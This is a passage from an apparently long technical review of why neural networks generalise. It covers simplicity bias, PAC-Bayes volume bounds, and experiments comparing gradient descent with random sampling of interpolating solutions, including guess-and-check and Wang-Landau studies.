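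The calculation depends heavily on coarse weights. With 32 bits per weight instead of three possible values, the same 8,840 weights take about 196,000 nats to specify, and the limit rises to 96%. This overstates the difficulty, because slightly different weights will often give the same labels. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights that counts these near-copies, provided that the training examples are some distance from the points where the teacher's units switch. On bell-shaped data, they found these distances were so small that the continuous version was no better than the one for coarse weights.

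The other assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. A teacher with 10 hidden units can respond to only 10 weighted sums of the 784 pixels, which rules out many functions. This is less of a problem for convolutional networks, since their first layer takes only three colour channels. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that a teacher would have to be as small as about 241,000 parameters, with an eighth of the student's channels in each layer, to account for a test error of 30%. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and standard training might fail to find it even if it does.

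### Ten billion random networks

The teacher calculation shows that functions of small networks have a large volume, but it doesn't give the volumes of other functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured these directly on a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The network can compute nearly all of them.

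They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 10<sup>−19</sup>. The function in *r*th place had a probability close to 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If it holds all the way down the list, probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though the experiment could cover only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights had very little effect.

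They measured each function's simplicity using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. A program reads the list of 128 digits and splits it into words, adding a word to its dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the list forwards and backwards, times log<sub>2</sub> 128, or 7. A list with a repeating pattern splits into few words. All the functions with high probability had low complexity. They also had low complexity by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for the function, and the share of inputs for which changing a single digit changes the output.

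The network also learned simple functions better. When it was trained on part of the list, its error on the rest rose with the complexity of the target function. On completely random functions it did no better than guessing.

### Why probable functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with a result from algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest programs that produce a given output. Kamaludin Dingle and two of the same researchers had derived it for a wide class of maps. Applied to networks, it is

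*P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>,

where *K*(*f*) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have. The idea is to turn a high probability into a short description:

1. The architecture and the prior determine the probability of every function. A program that contains both could, given enough time, calculate the whole list.
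2. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable functions. The codeword for *f* has about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) bits.
3. The program and the codeword together describe *f*, so the shortest description of *f* cannot be longer. If the program takes *c* bits, then *K*(*f*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) + *c*.
4. Solving for the probability gives *P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*K*(*f*) + *c*</sup>.

The result is informative only if *c* is small compared with the complexity of a typical function. This is true for large networks, because a typical function of *n* yes-or-no inputs takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits to describe, while the description of a reasonable architecture grows only with the logarithm of *n*. But a function of seven inputs can be written out in 128 bits, or 16 typed characters, and in most programming languages a program that simulates a neural network is longer than that.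 The close fit in the seven-input experiment is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem cannot explain by itself.

### Simple functions with little volume

The inequality prevents complex functions from having a large volume, but it doesn't guarantee that simple functions have one. If an architecture gave all 2<sup>128</sup> functions the same probability, the function that always outputs 0 would have a probability of 2<sup>−128</sup>. This is far below its upper limit, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does "not prove that maps are biased" and only describes the form a bias will take if there is one.

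A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows that volume can be only loosely related to simplicity. The unit outputs 1 if *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is positive. If we draw the two weights and *b* uniformly between −1 and 1, the exact volumes are as follows.

| Function | Share of parameter space |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13/48 |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 | 2/48 |
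| Copy the first input | 2/48 |
| 1 if both inputs are 1 | 1/48 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 |

The two constant functions together fill more than half of the space, as a bias towards simplicity would suggest. But "at least one" has twice the volume of "both", although neither is obviously simpler. "Exactly one" fills none of the space because a single unit can't compute it.

Larger networks can compute such functions but still have trouble learning them. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by *M*, and report whether the remainder falls in the lower part of its range. A one-line program can do this for any *M*, but a smaller *M* makes the correct answer alternate more quickly as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the task for *M* = 10. For *M* = 7 and *M* = 4, it could fit the training examples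 perfectly but failed on new ones.

Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that such exceptions are uncommon, because a function produced by random parameters usually has a probability close to the upper limit for its complexity. But the target function comes from the task, not from random parameters, so it can still be one of the exceptions.

### A bound from the volume of functions

The PAC-Bayes bound based on the volume of all interpolating solutions needs only *P*(*U*), the total prior mass of the functions that fit the training data, rather than a measure of complexity. *P*(*U*) is far too small to estimate by sampling random networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with Gaussian processes. They could do this because the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution, in which the architecture determines how strongly the outputs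 for any two images are correlated. *P*(*U*) is the probability that the outputs for all the training images have the correct sign, which can be approximated well. On sets of ten images of digits, where they could also sample random networks directly, the two methods agreed closely.

They used 10,000 training images from each collection and merged the ten classes into two. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

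| Data | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

For the fully connected network on MNIST, the bound is close to the 16.1% that Dziugaite and Roy obtained for the same task using 55,000 images. But it is less secure than theirs, because it depends on an approximate *P*(*U*) and on the assumption that SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume.

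The bounds imply that the correct MNIST labels have a prior mass of about *e*<sup>−1,400</sup> under the convolutional network, far more than the *e*<sup>−6,931</sup> of an average labelling of 10,000 images into two classes. For CIFAR10, the implied mass of the correct labels is about *e*<sup>−6,600</sup>, which explains why the bound is hardly better than guessing. When the researchers replaced some labels with random ones, *P*(*U*) fell and the bound rose along with the test error.

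The results also depend on the prior's width. With a narrower prior, the fully connected network's bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, even though the network's test error was lower on MNIST. When Valle Pérez and colleagues set the prior's variance to match the weights that SGD produced, every bound was above 50%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis later tested a similar bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked how test error varied with dataset, training set size and architecture, including small design choices such as how a convolutional network summarises neighbouring pixels, but it could not capture the effect of network width.

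### What happens when the bias is weaker

A network biased towards simple functions might generalise well for some other reason. Testing whether the bias is responsible requires changing it, which is hard to do with ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues instead used networks with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this a chaotic regime, and the bias towards simple functions is weaker in it.

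They returned to functions of seven inputs, now with ten-layer networks, and drew the weights from bell curves with widths from 1 to 8. At width 1, the probabilities of functions looked much like those of a ReLU network. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with weights drawn at width 8 made significantly more errors than those with weights drawn at width 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

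The network of width 8 still strongly favours simple functions, with the simplest about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. Nearly all random networks of this width nevertheless computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If each has a probability proportional to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly even spread of this kind at width 1. If the probability falls only as 2<sup>−0.9*K*</sup>, a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

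Another test capped complexity by discarding every trained network above a limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error, because the limit then allowed more wrong functions. This made little difference to the network of width 1, which rarely learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

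Larger starting weights change both the prior and how gradient descent moves. Mingard and colleagues therefore calculated the complexity they would expect without any training. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. This predicted the main differences in complexity between the trained networks.

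They found a similar pattern when training on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Test error rose with a wider spread of starting weights and with more layers. On MNIST, a wider spread also made random networks more complex. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence that the prior is responsible is less direct.

### Which networks prefer simple functions

Teney and colleagues asked which parts of a network produce the bias. They drew random weights for many small architectures with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a grey-scale picture. Simple functions give smooth pictures, while complex ones give pictures that look like noise. They measured complexity by how much of the picture consists of rapid waves, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures agreed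 closely.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight size |
| Smoother relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower complexity |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
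| Multiplying units' outputs together | Higher complexity |
| Width of the layers | No effect |

Virtually all the random ReLU networks were simple. The same parameter space also contains complex functions, but they need precisely adjusted weights. In a ReLU network, larger weights make the picture's contrasts stronger without adding detail, because of the same scaling property that underlies the rescaling objection to flatness. Larger weights make a tanh curve steeper, however, which turns gradual changes into sudden ones.

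The bias extends to language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible. Switching to ReLU units made them simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex.

They also built a network whose parameters were the weights of the waves, so that it had no preference for slow waves over rapid ones. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but it barely generalised. A simple parameter-function map is therefore not enough to produce a useful bias.

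### Whether real targets are simple in the same sense

All these experiments rely on substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, each of which misses some regularities. Lempel-Ziv complexity is high for the digits of π, although a short program generates them. It also depends on the order of the inputs. The share of ones among the outputs is a cruder measure, which does not distinguish the regular pattern 10101010 from a random string with as many ones. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared only targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the network still learned those with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity better. It also generalised on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, so its bias must depend on some regularity that this measure misses. They leave open which measure best matches real-world regularities.

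A single number may not be enough to describe the bias. In the remainder task, Teney and colleagues biased tanh, Gaussian and sine networks towards more complex functions by multiplying the input of every unit by a constant. With the right constant, some of these networks learned all three versions of the task, and the harder versions needed a larger constant. Others failed with every constant, even though their complexity could be matched to the target's.

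By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner has the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps on real data only because the functions people want to learn are unusual among all possible functions. Mingard and colleagues argue that image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR10 are relatively simple, and that the success of networks across many sciences suggests the natural world has structure that suits this bias. The second argument is partly circular if the aim is to explain that success. Teney and colleagues add that engineers kept ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation because they worked on real data, so the match between the networks' bias and the data is partly the result of a long search.

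The prior mass *P*(*U*) is a more direct check, because it measures how well a network's prior suits a particular set of labels and requires no definition of simplicity. By this measure, the prior suits the labels well for handwritten digits and poorly for CIFAR10, at least for the two architectures in the 2018 experiments.

Pakman and colleagues argue that large volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the target, so saying that well-generalising functions have a large volume mostly restates what needs explaining. A bias towards simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the network and its prior, which one can measure before choosing any task.

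The simplest function that fits the training data is not always the intended one. In an experiment by Teney and colleagues, each training image contained a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either the digit or the colour was enough to predict the label. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, so they failed on test images where only the digit was informative. Networks with an intermediate bias learned the digits best.

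## Does training find solutions in proportion to their volume?

Training finds solutions only roughly in proportion to their volume. In one large experiment, gradient descent and an approximation to random sampling mostly found the same functions. But in most direct comparisons, gradient descent found networks that predicted better than a typical random network that fits the same data. These comparisons cover only small problems, because random networks that fit more than a few dozen examples are extremely hard to find.

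### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for several claims. In what Scherlis and Belrose call the strong version, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at a parameter setting *w* is then proportional to *P*(*w*) × *e*<sup>−*L*(*w*)</sup>, where *P*(*w*) is the prior density and *L*(*w*) is the training loss. If two groups of solutions fit the data equally well, training can favour one only if it has more prior mass.

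Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. It holds for Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent that adds random noise of a suitable strength at every step, but only if training runs for an unrealistically long time. SGD is also noisy, because it calculates each step from a random batch of examples. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space. In practice, the noise is stronger in directions where the loss is more curved.

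Scherlis and Belrose illustrate the problem with a quadratic loss. Suppose the loss has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 4, and their starting values come from a bell curve of width 1.

1. After a time *t*, gradient descent in tiny steps has multiplied a parameter with curvature *h* by *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>.
2. At *t* = 2, the spread of possible values is therefore 0.14 in the first direction and 0.0003 in the second, a ratio of about 400.
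3. In the Bayesian posterior, the width in each direction is 1/√(1 + *βh*), where *β* is the inverse temperature. The ratio of the two widths is never more than 2.

More training makes the mismatch worse, because the ratio grows as *e*<sup>3*t*</sup>. Adding noise of equal strength in both directions would eventually bring the ratio back to about 2. But if the noise's variance were proportional to the curvature, both directions would end up with the same width.

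This mismatch may have little effect on predictions, since networks at the bottom of one valley often compute almost the same function. It matters more which of the many zero-loss solutions training reaches, and gradient descent can sample these solutions exactly from the Bayesian posterior. This happens, for example, in the linear model *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> with one training example whose inputs and label all equal 1. Every setting with *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 fits it. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> keeps its starting value. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell-shaped prior of equal width in both directions, their difference is independent of their sum. The final weights therefore follow exactly the prior restricted to the line of solutions. The same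 is true of any linear model with more weights than examples. The argument fails for a neural network, because the directions in which gradient descent moves the weights change during training.

Scherlis and Belrose also describe two weaker versions. The basin version allows any distribution of solutions within a low-loss region, and only claims that the chance of ending in a region is proportional to its prior mass. The other version compares two regions *A* and *B* that both have low training loss:

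chance of ending in *A* / chance of ending in *B* = (prior mass of *A* / prior mass of *B*) × (average boost in *A* / average boost in *B*).

The boost at a setting is the factor by which training has multiplied its prior probability density, so it is 1 everywhere before training starts. The claim is that even at the end of training, the ratio of the masses matters more than the ratio of the boosts. For example, if *A* has 10<sup>100</sup> times the mass of *B*, but the boost is 10<sup>30</sup> times larger in *B*, training still ends in *A* 10<sup>70</sup> times as often as in *B*.

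Pakman and colleagues instead define the hypothesis by test error, as the claim that among parameter settings with zero training error, those with low test error have a large volume. This claim is about parameter space, not training. To check it, they compare the test accuracy of a typical solution with zero training error with that of a solution found by gradient descent. If gradient descent does much better, it must be finding solutions that are rare among those that fit the data, so the strong version is false too. If the two do equally well, the strong version could still be false, because different functions can have the same test error.

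### Do the two methods find the same functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared individual functions rather than average accuracy. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible functions fit the training set.

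They trained the network up to a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the training data with no errors. They then counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide random network. Valle Pérez and colleagues had used the same approximation to estimate function volume.

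SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. If all the functions that fit the training data were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

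Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with several other optimisers and with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing. The agreement was looser but still reasonable for a network that classified film reviews. Adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, made the most probable function with a single test error more probable under both methods. They conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size.

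They also tested the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average test error was 1.69%, close to that of the other two methods, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two methods find the same solutions.

The result for SGD has limits. The Bayesian side of the comparison is an approximation for infinite width, so it may not match what random sampling would do in a network of ordinary width. With only 100 test images, many different networks also count as the same function. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent and that some images were much harder than others, so the agreement on hundreds of functions may largely reflect agreement on the error rates for the 100 individual images. The researchers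 also could not measure how often SGD finds functions with high test error, because such functions never appeared in their runs.

### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check avoids the approximation by drawing random weights for a real network until one setting fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used it to test whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR10, given 2 to 32 training examples. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to fit the training examples perfectly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, so random solutions did not have to generalise.

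Guess-and-check had about the same test accuracy as SGD, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone can explain generalisation when there is little data. But they compared only networks with similar training loss, after normalising the weights of each layer. Without matching for loss, SGD did much better, because most guess-and-check solutions had a higher loss. The matched comparison tests whether solutions with the same loss generalise equally well however one finds them, whereas the volume hypothesis is about typical solutions, whose loss differs between the two methods.

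For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping changes that help. Networks trained with these methods also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But the methods search step by step from a starting point, so the results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge.

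Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found two problems with it. The first was that the starting weights, which lay between −1 and 1, were unusually large for this network and produced large outputs. With such large outputs, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are already close to zero once the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then barely changes the weights, which leaves some training examples close to the boundary between the two classes.

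They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 with each choice of starting weights. With the original choice, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. Scaling the starting weights in the standard way raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3%. It did not improve guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

The second problem was how to compare losses. Once a ReLU network fits its training data, scaling up its weights brings the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero, so any comparison needs a normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues had in effect divided the network's output by the product of the norms of its weight matrices. This product is a loose upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input, and it can become looser as layers get wider. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest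 change they found at any training or test image. With this normalisation, wider guess-and-check networks looked less accurate at a fixed normalised loss, which reversed one of the original conclusions. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not depend on the normalisation.

They also started SGD from solutions that guess-and-check had found. These already fitted the training data, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So on this task, the solutions SGD tends to find occupy only a small part of the volume of interpolating solutions.

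Volume still accounts for much of the accuracy. Guessing would get 50% of the test images right. Random networks that fit just 16 images get 82.8% right, about 33 points more, and SGD adds another 13.5 points.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR10. Making networks wider improved the accuracy of SGD but mostly didn't change the accuracy of guess-and-check or the probability that a random network fits the data. The benefit of width must therefore come from SGD. Making networks deeper lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check, and the accuracy of SGD either fell or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data, which suggests that they compute more complex functions.

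### Estimating volume without guessing

Guess-and-check soon takes too many guesses. A random function fits 32 examples from two classes with probability 2<sup>−32</sup>, or about one in 4 billion, and each extra example doubles the number of guesses needed. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of atoms with a given energy, because some arrangements are far too rare to find by chance. They call the logarithm of such a count, or of a volume, entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of their methods to a small network that separates points on a spiral. Typical solutions with no training errors had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

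In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the parameters as particles and simulated their motion to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Across four tasks, typical solutions generally predicted at least as well as SGD solutions with the same training loss. On MNIST, a typical solution had a test accuracy of 76%, against 68% for SGD. This "high-entropy advantage" shrank as networks got wider.

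The MNIST network had only 362 parameters and was trained on 250 images, which is about 1.4 parameters per image. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment had 33 per image. Such a low ratio makes the MNIST result weak evidence about the networks that the volume hypothesis is meant to explain. Comparing networks at equal training loss also leaves out any benefit SGD gets from reaching a lower loss.

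*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger high-entropy advantage in networks that show grokking. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass instead of forming an ordered crystal. On this view, gradient-based optimisers lower the loss too quickly and trap the network in a solution that fits the training data but predicts badly. Fan and colleagues found that the region around a grokking network shrinks as its test accuracy rises. The two findings are compatible, because the good solutions may be sharp but very numerous.

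### The Wang-Landau study

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein had reached a different conclusion from Yang and colleagues because they used much less data. They tested this by measuring volume for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, drawn equally from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

Each weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. A network with *N* weights has 2<sup>*N*</sup> settings, and *g*(*A*, *Q*) is the number of them with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. The base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper network has an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one has 151,862 weights.

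A random walk that flips weights without any guidance would almost never reach a setting that fits the training data. The Wang-Landau algorithm corrects for this by making the walk avoid common combinations of accuracies. It starts with the same estimate of *g* for every combination and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a new setting by flipping a few weights, between three and nine in this study.
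2. Calculate the training accuracy *A*′ and test accuracy *Q*′ of the new setting.
3. Move there with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the current combination by a factor *f*, which starts at *e*, and add one to a count of visits to that combination.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly, for instance when the least visited combination has at least 80% of the average count, set the counts back to zero and replace *f* with its square root.

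Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. If one combination has 1,000 times as many settings as another, an unguided walk would visit it 1,000 times as often. The guided walk visits both equally often only when the estimate of *g* for the larger one is also 1,000 times as high, so even visits mean that the estimates are in the right proportions. The estimates are rough in the early rounds, when *f* is large, and the later rounds refine them with *f* close to 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln *f* had fallen from 1 to 2<sup>−17</sup>.

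To save time, they considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range about ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided this range into four or six overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, with occasional swaps between neighbouring walks. Each step still required evaluating the network on the whole test set of 10,000 images. The longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

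The number of settings with no training errors peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a network chosen at random from them would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value. The table compares this typical accuracy with the average accuracy of the same networks after gradient descent on the full training set. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

| Data and network | 30 examples: random / gradient descent | 300 examples: random / gradient descent | 600 examples: random / gradient descent |
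|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

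Gradient descent was more accurate in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, the lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Pakman and colleagues also trained with small-batch SGD, whose lead on the same task fell from 27.4 points to 11.7 and then 6.7. Gradient descent on the full training set beat SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so small-batch noise cannot have caused the advantage here.

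As the number of examples rose from 30 to 300, the lead shrank for every network, on both data sets and with both training methods. From 300 to 600 examples, it grew in four of the twelve comparisons. On MNIST, gradient descent's lead for the deeper network rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points, and SGD's rose from 6.5 to 7.1. On Fashion-MNIST, SGD's lead rose from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. All four increases are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

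A shrinking lead in percentage points does not necessarily mean that random networks are catching up, because the lead cannot be large when both methods make few errors. With 30 MNIST examples, the random base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one. The ratio rises to 2.0 with 300 examples and 2.2 with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment therefore does not show whether the two methods' error rates would converge with the full training set of 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as in the largest set tested.

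Direct sampling could not have produced these results. With 300 to 600 MNIST training examples, a random base network that fits them all classifies at most about 75% of new images correctly. Each added example therefore rules out at least about a quarter of the remaining networks, so going from 300 to 600 examples makes networks that fit all the data at least about 10<sup>37</sup> times rarer.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

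Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the training set grows. They argue that this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues.

The amount of data can't be the only reason for the disagreement, because the two MNIST experiments used similar numbers of images. Yang and colleagues used only 250, and Pakman and colleagues still found that gradient descent led by 8 to 17 points with 300. Network size may also explain some of the disagreement, because the base network had about 200 times as many weights as the one with 362 parameters, and the high-entropy advantage shrinks as networks get wider. The studies also differed in the kind of weights they used and in whether they compared solutions at equal training loss.

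The peaks in the Wang-Landau study narrowed with more data, so interpolating networks had more similar test accuracies. Pakman and colleagues relate this to their view that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias. Each new example rules out more functions, and the remaining prior mass concentrates on the smaller set that fits the data. But narrower peaks also mean that solutions with test accuracy a given number of points above the peak are rarer. Gradient descent may therefore be reaching less typical solutions even as its accuracy advantage over the peak shrinks.

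### What theory says about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied guess-and-check in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a matrix from limited information, such as some of its entries, by writing it as a product of other matrices. The number of matrices in the product corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner dimension to its width. They proved that guess-and-check generalises better as depth increases but worse as width increases. They believe the width result is the first case where guess-and-check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

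The behaviour of random matrices suggests why. Each entry in the product of two random matrices is a sum with as many terms as the inner dimension. When that dimension is large, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so fitting the known entries doesn't help predict the missing ones. In a product of many random matrices, a few directions dominate, so the product is close to a matrix of low rank, whose rows are combinations of a few patterns. The known entries then strongly constrain the missing ones, which helps prediction if the true matrix also has low rank.

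The image experiments do not show the same pattern. Peleg and Hein found that increasing width had little effect on guess-and-check, while increasing depth made it worse. In the Wang-Landau study, wider random networks were slightly more accurate in five of six comparisons, while depth had mixed effects. Larger networks seem to have better typical solutions only for some architectures and tasks, so a general argument from volume cannot explain why larger networks generalise better.

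Other theory gives guarantees for typical solutions. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a slightly less tight version of their guess-and-check theorem that does not assume a narrow teacher network and depends only on the probability that a random network fits the training data. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved that overfitting is "tempered" in a deep network with binary weights chosen at random from those that fit noisy labels perfectly. Fitting the noise raises the network's test error above the lowest possible level, but the network still does better than guessing. These results show that typical solutions can be good, but not that gradient descent finds them.

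### Where typical solutions are sharp

The binary perceptron is a simple model in which the solutions that make up most of the total volume are not the flattest ones. It is a single unit in which each weight is either −1 or 1, and its output is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A solution is flat if many of the settings reached by changing the sign of a few weights also fit the training data.

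Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and colleagues studied the solutions of this model in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning* (2015). Nearly all the solutions are isolated, meaning that one has to flip many weights to get from one to the next, and algorithms find these extremely hard to reach. But simple learning algorithms surprisingly easily find rare regions where solutions lie close together. Solutions in these dense regions are robust to changes in the weights and generalise better than typical solutions.

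Suppose there are 10<sup>100</sup> isolated solutions and one dense cluster of 10<sup>60</sup>. Guess-and-check would end in the cluster with a probability of about 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is the cluster's share of the total volume, while a simple learning algorithm might end there nearly every time. Training would then be heavily biased towards flat solutions and would generalise better as a result. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence is 92 nats higher for a posterior spread over the cluster than for one spread over all the solutions, so the PAC-Bayes bound on test error would be higher for the cluster even though its networks predict better.

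Something similar may have happened in the Wang-Landau study, which also used networks with binary weights. Gradient descent found better solutions than typical ones there, but Pakman and colleagues did not measure whether those solutions lay in dense regions, so this is a guess.

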